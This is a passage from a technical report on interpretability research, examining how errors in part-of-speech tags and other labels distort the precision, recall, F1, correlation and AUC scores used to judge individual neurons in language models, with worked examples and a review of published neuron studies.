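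### Why overall accuracy misleads

Manning (2011) reported in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* that good taggers label about 97.3 per cent of words and 56 per cent of whole sentences correctly. The two figures are consistent, since a tagger with that accuracy per word would get every word right in 56 per cent of 21-word sentences if errors were independent.

Neither figure measures how reliable a particular label is. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens have a property, and a tagger marks all of them but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other tokens. In 10,000 tokens, it marks 100 correctly and 99 of the other 9,900 wrongly. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, but its label precision is only 0.50.

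In general, if p is the share of tokens with the property, r is the label recall and f is the share of other tokens that get the label by mistake, then

label precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

When p is small, even a tiny f can greatly reduce label precision. With r = 1 and p = 0.01, f would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent for precision to reach 0.95.

CLAWS provides a real example. UCREL's own estimate in UCREL's *CLAWS part-of-speech tagger for English* is an accuracy of 96 to 97 per cent, depending on the type of text. For the British National Corpus, UCREL checked a sample of 50,000 words by hand in 2000. Where CLAWS had given a word two tags, keeping only the first left 2.0 per cent of all words with the wrong tag. The counts for individual tags vary much more, and they give the label precision and recall in the last two columns:

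| Tag | Words tagged | False labels | Missed labels | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular common noun | 7,712 | 205 | 152 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Past tense, ordinary verbs | 1,060 | 78 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Past participle, ordinary verbs | 1,244 | 72 | 87 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Present-tense base form, ordinary verbs | 644 | 112 | 13 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Unclassified, such as foreign words | 158 | 4 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
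| "was" and "were" | 663 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The present-tense base form, as in "they walk", makes up about 1 per cent of the sample. CLAWS wrongly gave this tag to only 0.23 per cent of the other words, but because the form is rare, those errors made up 17 per cent of the words with the tag. About half of the mistagged words were infinitives, as in "to walk", and nearly a third were nouns.

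For past-tense verbs, 64 of the 78 false labels were participles and the other 14 were adjectives. The suffix rule "ends in -ed" also makes errors on these words. CLAWS makes far fewer of these errors, but context does not always show which label is correct.

The way a researcher groups the tags can hide these errors. "Ordinary verbs" in the table excludes be, have and do, which have their own tags. Their past forms make up 992 of the 2,034 past-tense verbs in the sample, and CLAWS labelled all of them correctly. Including them raises label precision from 0.93 to 0.96 and label recall from 0.94 to 0.97. A neuron study that reports a single tagging accuracy for all past-tense verbs would therefore understate the error rate on verbs like "walked" and "took".

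CLAWS also marks some doubtful cases by giving a word two tags. In the sample, 90 words had two tags with past tense first, and the first tag was right for 62 of them. Dropping these words reduces the share of false past-tense labels from 7.4 to 5.2 per cent, but it also removes many of the hardest cases, so the remaining words are an easier test for a neuron.

### Text the tagger was not built for

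A tagger normally gives every word a tag, even when no tag makes much sense. The *BNC User Reference Guide*, which documents the British National Corpus, warns that the CLAWS tagger is not very successful at spotting foreign words, which should be tagged "unclassified". In the sample, CLAWS failed to give this tag to 29 words that should have had it, and labelled at least 25 of them as nouns. An English tagger run on a French paragraph or a page of Python will likewise label many words as nouns and verbs. Someone searching for noun neurons in mixed internet text should remove such passages first or score them separately.

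Nonstandard spelling can cause tagging errors, but informal language in itself does not necessarily do so. UCREL's sample had an error rate of 1.9 per cent for speech and 2.0 per cent for writing, although only 5,000 of the words came from speech. Transcribers mostly use standard spelling, however, while people on social media often do not. *BNC! Handle with care! Spelling and tagging errors in the BNC* (Mitton, Hardcastle and Pedler, 2007) gives the example "You loose your no-claims bonus", where the writer meant the verb "lose". A tagger that relies heavily on its dictionary may well label "loose" as an adjective.

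A tagger's published accuracy should be measured on text like that in the neuron study, because accuracy on newspapers is a poor guide to accuracy on code comments or chat messages. The score should also be for the exact label and software version used, since developers may report separate scores for parts of speech, morphology and dependency roles.

### The last 3 per cent

Some errors counted against taggers are errors in the gold labels. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin summarise Manning's analysis of the tagging errors that remained in 2011. In about 58 per cent of them, the gold label was unclear, inconsistent or wrong. Roughly 20 per cent required difficult linguistic analysis, and 16 per cent were cases a tagger could have got right. Words the tagger had not seen in training, or had not seen with the correct tag, made up about 9 per cent. These shares add up to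 103 per cent, so they are approximate.

One example in the slides is "They set up absurd situations, detached from reality", where "set" could be past or present and the sentence doesn't show which. Another is "discontinued operations", where "discontinued" could be an adjective or a participle. Annotators need a convention for such cases, and different annotators may apply it differently.

If doubtful gold labels account for 58 per cent of a 2.7 per cent error rate, then the tagger disagrees with a doubtful gold label on about 1.6 per cent of all words. The true share of doubtful gold labels is probably higher, because a tagger trained on a treebank can learn the treebank's mistakes, and the error rate doesn't include words where the two agree on a wrong label.

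Manning expected little further progress from better machine learning alone. The slides list a score of 97.5 per cent for a later neural tagger, which is consistent with this. But the scores are hard to interpret, because a tagger loses a point when it corrects a mistake in the gold labels. The main lesson for a neuron study is that gold labels for tense and participles still need a check, since the annotators had trouble with these, among others.

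### Which labels the main studies used

Published neuron studies have used both gold and tagger labels. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied neurons in translation and language models in three languages. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) looked for part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3, a much larger model. The table compares the grammatical labels used in these two papers with those used in the studies from earlier sections.

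| Study | Source of part-of-speech labels | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | MXPOST for English, TreeTagger for French, LoPar for German | tagger |
| Durrani and colleagues | Penn Treebank | gold |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2023 | a treebank | gold |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | spaCy | tagger |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | British National Corpus, tagged by CLAWS | tagger |

Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier on neuron activations from 20,000 automatically tagged sentences and tested it on 4,000 more. For English parts of speech, the classifier agreed with the tagger, MXPOST, on 93.5 per cent of words when it used a translation model's neurons. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6 per cent. The 1.9-point gap is smaller than a typical tagger's error rate, but it may still be real because both methods were scored against the same labels. Part of the 93.5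 per cent, however, could come from the classifier learning MXPOST's systematic errors.

They describe neuron 1902 as strongly positive on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs. But their example of a past-tense verb, "misappropriated" in "funds misappropriated under the Qadhafi regime", is a participle. The neuron might respond to past forms in general, or the tagger might have mislabelled the word, and it is unclear from this example alone which is true.

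Dalvi and colleagues also found several dozen important neurons each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but fewer than ten for some closed categories, such as "when" and "where". Label errors could contribute to this pattern, because taggers make more mistakes on open categories. CLAWS, for instance, mislabelled almost no articles or personal pronouns. But Durrani and colleagues later found a similar contrast using gold labels from the Penn Treebank, with verbs spread across many neurons and interjections across few. Tagger error is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

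For other tasks, Durrani and colleagues used labels for phrase boundaries and for detailed syntactic categories. Programs produced both sets by converting the Penn Treebank's hand-checked analyses into another format. These labels are close to gold labels, but any error in the original can pass into all three sets, so agreement between results on these tasks is weaker evidence than agreement between separately annotated texts. Durrani and colleagues took their semantic labels from the Parallel Meaning Bank, which combines automatic analysis with human correction. Dalvi and colleagues also took their semantic labels, for English only, from existing annotated data.

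Durrani and colleagues also tested whether their classifier was just memorising words. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained the classifier to predict it. Using all of BERT's neurons, the classifier predicted these labels correctly about 82 per cent of the time. With only the 400 best neurons, its accuracy fell to about 64 per cent, while its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the selected neurons' accuracy on parts of speech, but the test cannot detect wrong labels in the treebank.

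### A treebank with two names

The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues gives two different sources for its grammatical labels. The text of its appendix names the Penn Treebank, but a table in the same appendix lists the English Web Treebank (EWT). EWT is more likely to be the source because the study's labels, such as PROPN for proper nouns and "Tense_Past", follow Universal Dependencies, which EWT uses. EWT is also closer in size to the study's 281,044 tokens. It has about 250,000 words, while the Penn Treebank's newspaper section alone has about a million.

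Both collections have gold labels, so the labels did not come from a tagger, whichever collection the study used. But anyone trying to repeat the study needs to know which it was, because EWT contains blogs, emails and reviews, while the best-known part of the Penn Treebank contains articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. "Tense_Past" in Universal Dependencies also covers participles, so a neuron that fires only on simple past verbs would have low apparent recall on that label, even with perfect annotation.

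For programming languages, the study removes doubtful labels by filtering on classifier confidence, but 90 per cent confidence means 90 per cent accuracy only if the classifier is well calibrated. The filter also favours typical files. A neuron that works well on typical Python might do worse on short scripts or files that mix languages, and the filtered data would contain few of these. Accuracy was lowest for HTML and XML, which Gurnee and colleagues attributed to the large amount of plain text in such files.

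### Rules and a tagger in one study

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues used both rules and a tagger to produce labels. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and looked for neurons that were active on the same tokens in all five. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold. They then tested these neurons against the labels.

The researchers used rule labels to find neurons for particular words and individual letters. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron was most active on that letter and also responded to tokens that begin with it. They used labels from spaCy to find neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms. Neither source was enough for topics, so they used the name of each document's dataset and topics they had labelled by hand. They acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons without a category.

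All of the yes-or-no labels went into the same formula, the share of variance explained. The rule for digits is exact, so a neuron that perfectly detects digits can score 1, but a neuron that perfectly detects plural nouns will score lower if spaCy makes any mistakes in labeling plurals. The scores can still rank neurons for a single label, but if a letter neuron scores higher than a plural neuron, the difference might partly reflect better labels. The test text also included non-English passages, where the tagger's labels are least reliable.

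### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

The British National Corpus is a standard reference corpus with a tag on every word, but not all of its tags are gold labels. *A Brief Users' Guide to the Grammatical Tagging* explains that CLAWS tagged the corpus's 100 million words automatically, and that nobody had the opportunity to correct them all by hand.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues reduced the problem by filtering their examples. They truncated sentences from the corpus and used the tag of the next word as the label. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten continuations of each fragment, and spaCy tagged the first new word in each. The researchers kept a fragment only if all ten words had the same part of speech as the original next word. They also merged detailed tags into four broad classes (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which removes confusion between, for example, past-tense verbs and participles.

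This filter probably removed many wrong labels, since a mistaken tag on the original word would usually conflict with the tags on the continuations. However, spaCy and CLAWS tagged different words, so their agreement mainly shows that the next part of speech was easy to predict. The final 4,800 fragments therefore provide little evidence about how the neurons behave when several parts of speech are possible.

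The researchers used half of the fragments to select neurons that contributed strongly to the model's predictions and whose contribution varied with the part of speech. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1 per cent of those in the layers they examined. On the other half, they trained a classifier for each layer to predict the next part of speech, using as input which of the selected neurons ranked among the top contributors. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 73 per cent in the first five layers and 92 per cent in the last five.

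They then switched off the selected neurons and counted how often the model's next word changed to a different part of speech. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Original part of speech | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% | 55.1 |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% | 41.8 |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% | about 36 |
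| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% | 17.4 |

Tagging errors are unlikely to explain differences this large, because they would also affect the random comparison, where the part of speech rarely changed. The choice of comparison is a weaker point. The selected neurons were among those that mattered most to the model's predictions, so switching them off might disrupt its output in general. A fairer test would switch off equally influential neurons that showed no preference for a part of speech. It would also help to switch off only the verb neurons and check whether verb predictions worsened more than noun predictions. The experiment gives good evidence that these neurons affect the next word's part of speech, but much weaker evidence that grammar is their specific role.

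### Language models and volunteers as annotators

A language model can label properties that no tagger covers, such as sarcasm or text about fantasy games. The researcher describes the property in a prompt, supplies some text, and asks for a yes or no for each word or passage. This task differs from describing a neuron, although papers often call both "labelling". A model might describe a neuron well and still make many mistakes when it applies that description to 10,000 tokens.

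A language model's prompt has to define the labels as an annotation guideline would. If it specifies only "past-tense verbs", the model may count participles in one sentence and not in the next. Labels can also become misaligned in long lists. If the model returns 99 labels for 100 words, every label after the missing one may be off by one. Asking the model to repeat each word beside its label makes the gap easy to find.

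Running the same prompt twice shows how consistent the labels are, but a model can consistently make the same mistake, such as labelling every participle as a past-tense verb. Measuring accuracy requires a comparison with gold labels, and even this can overestimate the model's accuracy, because well-known treebanks may have been in its training data. Fresh text that the researcher has labelled by hand gives a safer estimate. The researcher should also record the exact model version, since a provider may change or withdraw it.

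Labels can also come from people who were not working as annotators. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the tags that Stack Exchange users attach to their own posts, such as "baseball", instead of descriptions written by a language model. They matched these tags to sparse-autoencoder features in Google's language model Gemma 2 by how often each feature was active in a post. They then tested the matches by forcing a feature to be active and checking whether the model wrote about the topic.

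Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered the model's writing far better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, though still not as well as asking for the topic in a prompt. They also screened features for their effect on output and tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether a text included the topic.

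User tags are likely to miss many labels, because people don't have to tag every topic in a post. The scoring method makes these missed labels a bigger problem. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a label is, so Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted it as if every tag occurred in one post in 1,000. For a tag on 5 per cent of posts, each firing on an untagged post then counts about 53 times, even if the post should have had the tag.

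In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is active on 45 of them and on five untagged posts. Its ordinary F1 is 0.90, but its adjusted F1 is 0.25. If those five posts were about baseball and their authors had left out the tag, the true score would be 0.95 on either measure. The adjustment makes common and rare tags easier to compare, but it assumes that an untagged post lacks the topic.

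### What each source offers over a rule

A tagger's main advantage over a rule is that it can give the same spelling different labels depending on context. In the earlier invented example, the suffix rule with its added word lists reached a label precision of only 0.70, because it could not exclude participles. CLAWS reached 0.93 on ordinary past-tense verbs in real text, with a similar label recall. The comparison is rough, but a gap of that size is plausible for any property that depends on context. A tagger can also process the 100 million tokens that a large neuron study may need. An exact rule is better for a property such as "contains a digit", because a tagger could only introduce errors.

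A treebank is labelled using human judgement and written guidelines for difficult cases, but it is small. In a collection of 281,044 tokens, a property of one token in 10,000 occurs about 28 times. If a neuron fires on 21 of them, its recall is 0.75, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87. A rule or tagger applied to far more text would give a narrower interval, but its label errors could shift the estimate. Treebanks also cover only the properties their annotators chose to mark.

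A language model is most useful where nobody can write an adequate rule and no tagger or treebank covers the property. It costs more per token than either a rule or a tagger, so researchers may prefer to use it only on ambiguous words that a rule has first selected, such as every word ending in "-ed". The language model will then not label "took" or "went" unless the rule selects them too, so the rule needs to be broad enough to include nearly every true case of the property.

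## How random label errors change a neuron's scores

Every source of labels gets some wrong, and these errors affect the neuron's scores. The effect is easiest to work out when the errors are random, meaning that among tokens with the same true label, errors are equally common whether or not the neuron fires. For example, if a rule misses 40 per cent of past-tense verbs, it misses 40 per cent of those that activate the neuron and 40 per cent of those that don't.

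Many real rules and taggers violate this assumption because they fail on particular kinds of words. But the random case has exact formulas, which show how much a score can change even when the errors are unrelated to the neuron.

### Precision and recall

The formulas use six quantities. Some of the letters had other meanings in earlier sections.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | label miss rate: the share of tokens with the property that lack the label |
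| a | label false-alarm rate: the share of tokens without the property that carry the label |
| q | label precision: the share of labelled tokens that have the property |
| p | the neuron's true precision |
| s | the neuron's true recall |
| f | the neuron's false-alarm rate: the share of tokens without the property on which it fires |

To find the apparent precision, start with the tokens on which the neuron fires. A share p of them have the property, and 1 − m of those carry the label. The other 1 − p lack the property, but a share a of those carry the label by mistake. Adding the two groups gives

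apparent precision = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

For recall, start with the labelled tokens instead. A share q of them have the property, and the neuron fires on s of those. The remaining 1 − q are false labels, and the neuron fires on f of those, so

apparent recall = qs + (1 − q)f

Because a and f are usually tiny, apparent precision is close to p(1 − m) and apparent recall is close to qs. Missed labels therefore lower apparent precision, and false labels mainly lower apparent recall. If a rule produces no false labels, q is 1 and apparent recall equals true recall, however many true cases the rule misses.

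Suppose a text has 1,000,000 tokens, 10,000 of which have the property. A neuron fires on 9,000 of those and on 1,000 others, so its true precision and recall are both 0.90. A rule labels 60 per cent of the tokens that have the property and no others. A tagger labels 97 per cent of them, but it also labels 0.1 per cent of the tokens that lack the property.

| | Perfect labels | Rule | Tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
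| Labelled tokens | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,690 |
| Labelled tokens that have the property | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,700 |
| Labelled tokens on which the neuron fires | 9,000 | 5,400 | 8,731 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.873 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.817 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.844 |

The rule makes a good neuron look mediocre. The neuron appears to have 4,600 stray firings, but 3,600 of them are on true cases that the rule missed. Recall stays at 0.90 because the 6,000 labelled tokens are a random sample of the true cases.

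Even a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate makes the tagger produce 990 false labels, because 990,000 tokens lack the property. The neuron fires on about one of the 990 falsely labelled tokens, and the rest count as misses, which lowers its measured recall.

Even a neuron that detected the property perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.75 with this rule and 0.94 with this tagger. These ceilings equal the labels' F1 against the truth, because a perfect neuron fires exactly where the property is present.

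Label precision falls as a property becomes rarer, and the neuron's apparent recall falls with it. In the next table, only the share of tokens with the property changes, while the tagger stays the same and the neuron's true precision and recall stay at 0.90.

| Share of tokens with the property | Label precision | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
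| 1% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The three neurons are equally good, but a researcher who compared these F1 scores might conclude that the model has good neurons for common properties and poor ones for rare properties.

Random errors almost always lower a neuron's scores. Recall falls whenever there are false labels and the neuron fires more often on true cases than on other tokens. Precision can rise only if the neuron's true precision is below a/(a + m), which is about 0.03 for this tagger. So if the errors are random, a high score is good evidence for a neuron, but a low score could be due to either the neuron or the labels.

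### Correlation and variance explained

For correlation, the two kinds of error combine into a single factor:

apparent correlation = true correlation × correlation of the label with the truth

The reason is that random errors are unrelated to the activation, both among tokens with the property and among tokens without it. Any association between the label and the activation across the whole text must therefore come from whether tokens truly have the property. The formula holds for the full range of activations as well as for a yes-or-no record of firing.

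If b is the share of tokens with the property and l is the share with the label, then

correlation of the label with the truth = (1 − m − a) × √[b(1 − b) / (l(1 − l))]

This gives 0.77 for the rule and 0.94 for the tagger. When the property and the label are both rare, √(label recall × label precision) is a close approximation and easier to remember. For the rule, it is √(0.60 × 1), which is also 0.77.

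If the invented neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its true correlation with the property is 0.90. The apparent correlation is 0.69 with the rule's labels and 0.84 with the tagger's. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so label errors reduce it by the square of the factor by which they reduce the correlation. It falls from 0.81 to 0.48 with the rule's labels and to 0.71 with the tagger's.

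The squared factor gives the most variance a neuron can explain when the labels come from a tagger. CLAWS labels ordinary past-tense verbs with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94, so if its errors are random, even a perfect past-tense neuron could explain only about 87 per cent of the variance.

### Which rankings survive

Researchers often care more about which neuron is best for a property than about its exact score. Some measures rank neurons correctly even when the labels are poor.

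Let u be the share of unlabelled tokens that have the property. The mean activation on labelled tokens is a mixture of q parts true cases and 1 − q parts other tokens. On unlabelled tokens, the mixture is u and 1 − u. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

apparent difference of class means = (q − u) × true difference

AUC behaves the same way once chance performance, 0.5, is subtracted. AUC compares a random labelled token with a random unlabelled one. If both have the property, or neither does, the comparison is a coin toss. If the labelled token has the property and the other lacks it, the comparison is a fair test of the neuron, and if the two are the wrong way round, it counts in reverse. Weighting the four cases by how often they occur gives

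apparent AUC − 0.5 = (q − u) × (true AUC − 0.5)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this result for any method that gives each example a score, such as a neuron's activation. The paper's α is 1 − q and its β is u. The factor q − u depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every neuron and does not change their order. A researcher can therefore rank the neurons without knowing the error rates.

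Their proof also holds for any share of labelled examples, so it covers samples in which the researcher has changed that share. Menon and colleagues found strong evidence that few other measures are this robust. Among weighted sums of a classifier's false-alarm rate and miss rate, only those that weight the two equally stay linearly related to their true values under every such corruption. AUC has this property because it averages equally weighted sums over many thresholds.

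Correlation and variance explained also rank neurons in the same order despite the label errors if the researcher scores the neurons on ordinary text, because the errors multiply every neuron's correlation by the same factor. The order can change if the researcher resamples the text, since resampling changes the spread of each neuron's activations by a different amount.

The guarantee for AUC assumes errors of the kind described here. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) extends part of it to a broad class of errors that depend on the example. That extension addresses a narrower question, whether a method that learns to maximise AUC on labels with errors also comes to maximise it on the correct labels.

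The invented neuron's true AUC is 0.949, and it is 0.948 with the rule's labels and 0.908 with the tagger's. The rule misses 40 per cent of the true cases, but this barely changes AUC because the 4,000 missed tokens are a small fraction of the 994,000 unlabelled ones. A neuron's stray firings barely change AUC for the same reason, so the ranking that survives label errors may not be the one the researcher wants.

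F1 takes precision seriously, but label errors can change its rankings. The two neurons in this table have the same true F1.

| Neuron | True precision | True recall | True F1 | F1 with the rule | F1 with the tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.735 | 0.585 | 0.685 |
| Broad | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.522 | 0.695 |

Labels from the rule bias the comparison towards the selective neuron, and labels from the tagger bias it slightly towards the broad one. F1 equals twice the number of hits divided by the sum of firings and labelled tokens. Missed labels remove the same proportion of hits from both neurons but do not reduce firings, so F1 falls more for the neuron that fires more. If the broad neuron's precision were 0.65, its true F1 would be 0.77, higher than the selective neuron's. With the rule's labels, it would still score lower, at 0.55 against 0.585.

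A simple alternative is to multiply precision by recall. If the labels miss some cases but include no false ones, every neuron's product is multiplied by 1 − m, so the ranking stays the same. The selective and broad neurons tie at 0.57 with perfect labels and at 0.34 with the rule's labels. Menon and colleagues credit this observation to a 2003 paper by Lee and Liu.

These guarantees concern long-run averages. Label errors shrink the gaps between neurons' scores but not the random variation from one sample to the next, so a small sample can still put two neurons with similar scores in the wrong order.

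### When missed labels look like a broader neuron

Label errors also affect the conclusions researchers draw from a neuron's precision and recall. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high recall with low precision as a sign of a polysemantic or broader neuron, such as their passive-verb neuron. They interpret high precision with low recall as a sign of a narrower one, such as their neuron for most verbs.

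Missed labels produce the same pattern as a broad neuron. The invented neuron has a true precision of 0.90, yet with the rule it shows a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.54, which the reading rule would take as a sign of polysemanticity or breadth. The resemblance can be exact:

| | Good neuron, rule misses 40% | Broader neuron, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the property | 10,000 | 6,000 |
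| Labelled tokens | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Firings on labelled tokens | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Firings on unlabelled tokens | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Apparent precision | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The researcher sees only the middle rows, which are identical in the two cases, so no score based on firings and labels can separate them. Activation strength offers a hint, since a neuron should fire about as strongly on true instances the labels missed as on labelled ones. But a neuron that represents a broader property might also fire equally strongly on everything it responds to. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read the unlabelled tokens on which the neuron fires.

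Gurnee and colleagues examined where their two neurons fired, which makes their interpretation more credible than the scores alone would. The passive-verb neuron also fired on prepositions, which cannot be passive verbs that the annotators missed, so it does respond to more than passive verbs. Its firings on participles in clauses that modify a noun, like "built" in "a house built in 1900", are less clear. Many grammars treat these participles as passives, and under a guideline that did the same, those firings would be hits. Part of the neuron's low precision may therefore come from how the annotators defined a passive.

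False labels have the opposite effect. If half of the tokens the rule labels don't have the property, and the rule misses none that do, a perfect neuron has an apparent precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, as if it responded to only half of the property. False labels are unlikely to explain why the neuron that responds to most verbs missed the others. The verbs it missed fell into recognisable grammatical groups, such as passives and verbs used like adjectives to modify nouns, whereas random errors would have spread the misses across all kinds of verb.

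All of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words, such as "social security", had higher recall than precision. Missed labels can't explain the low precision, because the labels came from exact string matching.

### How rebalancing hides errors

When a property is rare, researchers often rebalance the data by keeping every labelled token and only a sample of the others, which raises precision. In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, labelled examples made up 20 per cent of the data for grammatical properties, 26 per cent for LaTeX and plain-text properties, and 11 per cent for human and programming languages.

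A formula gives the size of the rise. Let t be the share of labelled tokens in the sample, R the apparent recall, and F the share of unlabelled tokens on which the neuron fires. Then

precision in the sample = tR / [tR + (1 − t)F]

With the rule's labels, R is 0.90 and F is 4,600/994,000, or 0.46 per cent. In the full text t is 0.006, and the formula gives a precision of 0.54. If the researcher keeps all 6,000 labelled tokens and draws 24,000 of the rest at random, t is 0.20. The sample then contains about 111 of the 4,600 apparent stray firings, and precision rises to 0.98.

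| | Perfect labels | Rule | Tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the full text | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.873 |
| Precision with 20% labelled | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.994 |
| Recall in either case | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.817 |
| F1 in the full text | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.844 |
| F1 with 20% labelled | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.897 |

Rebalancing hides both the rule's missed labels and the neuron's own false alarms. Even with perfect labels, it raises precision from 0.90 to 0.996, which obscures the fact that one in ten of the neuron's firings in the original data is a mistake.

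Rebalancing also changes which label source looks better. The tagger gives the higher F1 in the full text, but the rule does in the rebalanced sample. This happens because the researcher keeps every labelled token, including the false labels, but drops most of the missed cases along with the other unlabelled tokens. A researcher who compared label sources on a rebalanced sample could easily pick the rule, even though it misses 40 per cent of the cases.

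In principle, the researcher can undo the rebalancing by giving each sampled token the weight it had in the full text. Each unlabelled token in the example represents about 41 others like it. The result is noisy when the sample is small, because it may depend on a few stray firings. A sample of 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled tokens would contain about four stray firings.

The effect is much weaker when the researcher draws the unlabelled tokens from a narrow group, as Gurnee and colleagues did for verb tense. Suppose the invented text has 40,000 verbs, of which 10,000 are in the past tense, and all of the neuron's stray firings are on other verbs. The 4,000 past-tense verbs that the rule missed make up 12 per cent of the 34,000 unlabelled verbs. If the researcher draws 24,000 of these, precision is 0.62. The missed labels still noticeably lower precision because there are far fewer irrelevant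 tokens to dilute them.

The same formula explains how the neuron for the titles of scientific papers could have an F1 above 0.95 in sampled data even though titles made up less than half of its activations. Suppose the neuron had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.97 in a sample in which 26 per cent of tokens were in titles. It would fire on about 1 per cent of tokens outside titles. If titles made up 1 per cent of ordinary text, the neuron's precision on that text would be about 0.48.

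The neuron's firings on section headings are errors if the property is "title of a paper", but correct if it is "title or heading", in which case the label missed them. The neuron looked almost perfect on the rebalanced score, so there was no reason to examine these firings. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a random sample from a large set of negatives contains few examples of any rare property, including any others that the neuron responds to.

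### Deleting and adding labels on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how 18 measures respond to random label errors. They started with correct labels and neurons whose best description was known, then altered the labels in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they deleted each label with probability one half. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to randomly chosen inputs until there were about twice as many labels as before.

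They wanted to find measures that detect when a description is too narrow or too broad. If a neuron responds to all pets, "dog" covers only some of the inputs that activate it, and "animal" covers too many. Random deletions and additions imitate these two mistakes. A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons.

The experiment covered eight settings with image and language models. The table swaps the paper's names for precision and recall to match this report's usage, and its AUC is the paper's "inverse AUC".

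| Measure | Neurons whose score fell after deletions | Neurons whose score fell after additions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Difference of class means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

These results match the formulas. Deleting labels lowers precision and has no systematic effect on recall. Recall fell for nearly half of the neurons, probably by chance, since a random half of the labels will contain a slightly higher or lower share of hits than the full set. Adding labels never lowers precision, because an extra label can only turn a firing without a label into a hit.

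Oikarinen and colleagues also simulated ideal neurons that matched their labels perfectly, with 500,000 inputs in each run. When the property occurred in 1 per cent of inputs, deleting half of the labels reduced the correlation from 1 to about 0.71, which is √0.5. The same deletion lowered AUC by only 0.0025, compared with 0.17 when the property occurred in about half of the inputs. The small drop in AUC thus comes from the rarity of the property, and Oikarinen and colleagues concluded that poor handling of rare properties explains most of the failures.

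One objection is that real mistakes in a description are not random. For example, describing a "dog" neuron as an "animal" neuron adds cats and bears, and a real neuron might fire weakly on some of them. The paper reports essentially the same results when the extra-labels test uses real broader categories instead of random additions. It also acknowledges that passing both tests does not prove that a measure is good. The 0.001 threshold is lenient, so a pass shows only that a measure moves in the right direction.

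Measures do better on the tests if their scores fall when labels are missing, but a researcher who knows that a rule misses many true cases may prefer a measure whose score stays the same. A researcher checking the description "dog" wants the score to show that the description leaves out cats, while one working with incomplete labels doesn't want the gaps to lower the neuron's score. Both aims are reasonable, but no measure can achieve both, because a description that is too narrow and a labelling that misses cases can produce identical data.

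Oikarinen and colleagues recognise that a measure that ignores missing labels is an advantage in studies that use a generative model to create inputs for a description. These studies count the generated inputs as positive and all others as negative, although some of the others also fit the description, so the labels are incomplete from the start. Oikarinen and colleagues still advise against relying on such a measure alone, and suggest combining a score from generated inputs with one from ordinary data.

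They also found a problem with a common labour-saving sampling method, which combines inputs that strongly activate the neuron with random inputs (here 25 of each). Correlation passed both tests on the full data, but on these samples extra labels lowered its score for only 60 per cent of neurons. In the simulation with a property in 1 per cent of inputs, extra labels lowered the correlation score by 0.15 on the full data but by only 0.003 on the sample. Rebalancing by activation in this way hides false labels because most of them are on inputs that don't activate the neuron, and the sample contains very few of these. Rebalancing by label instead hides missed labels, as the title neuron's data would have done.

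### Training a probe on wrong labels

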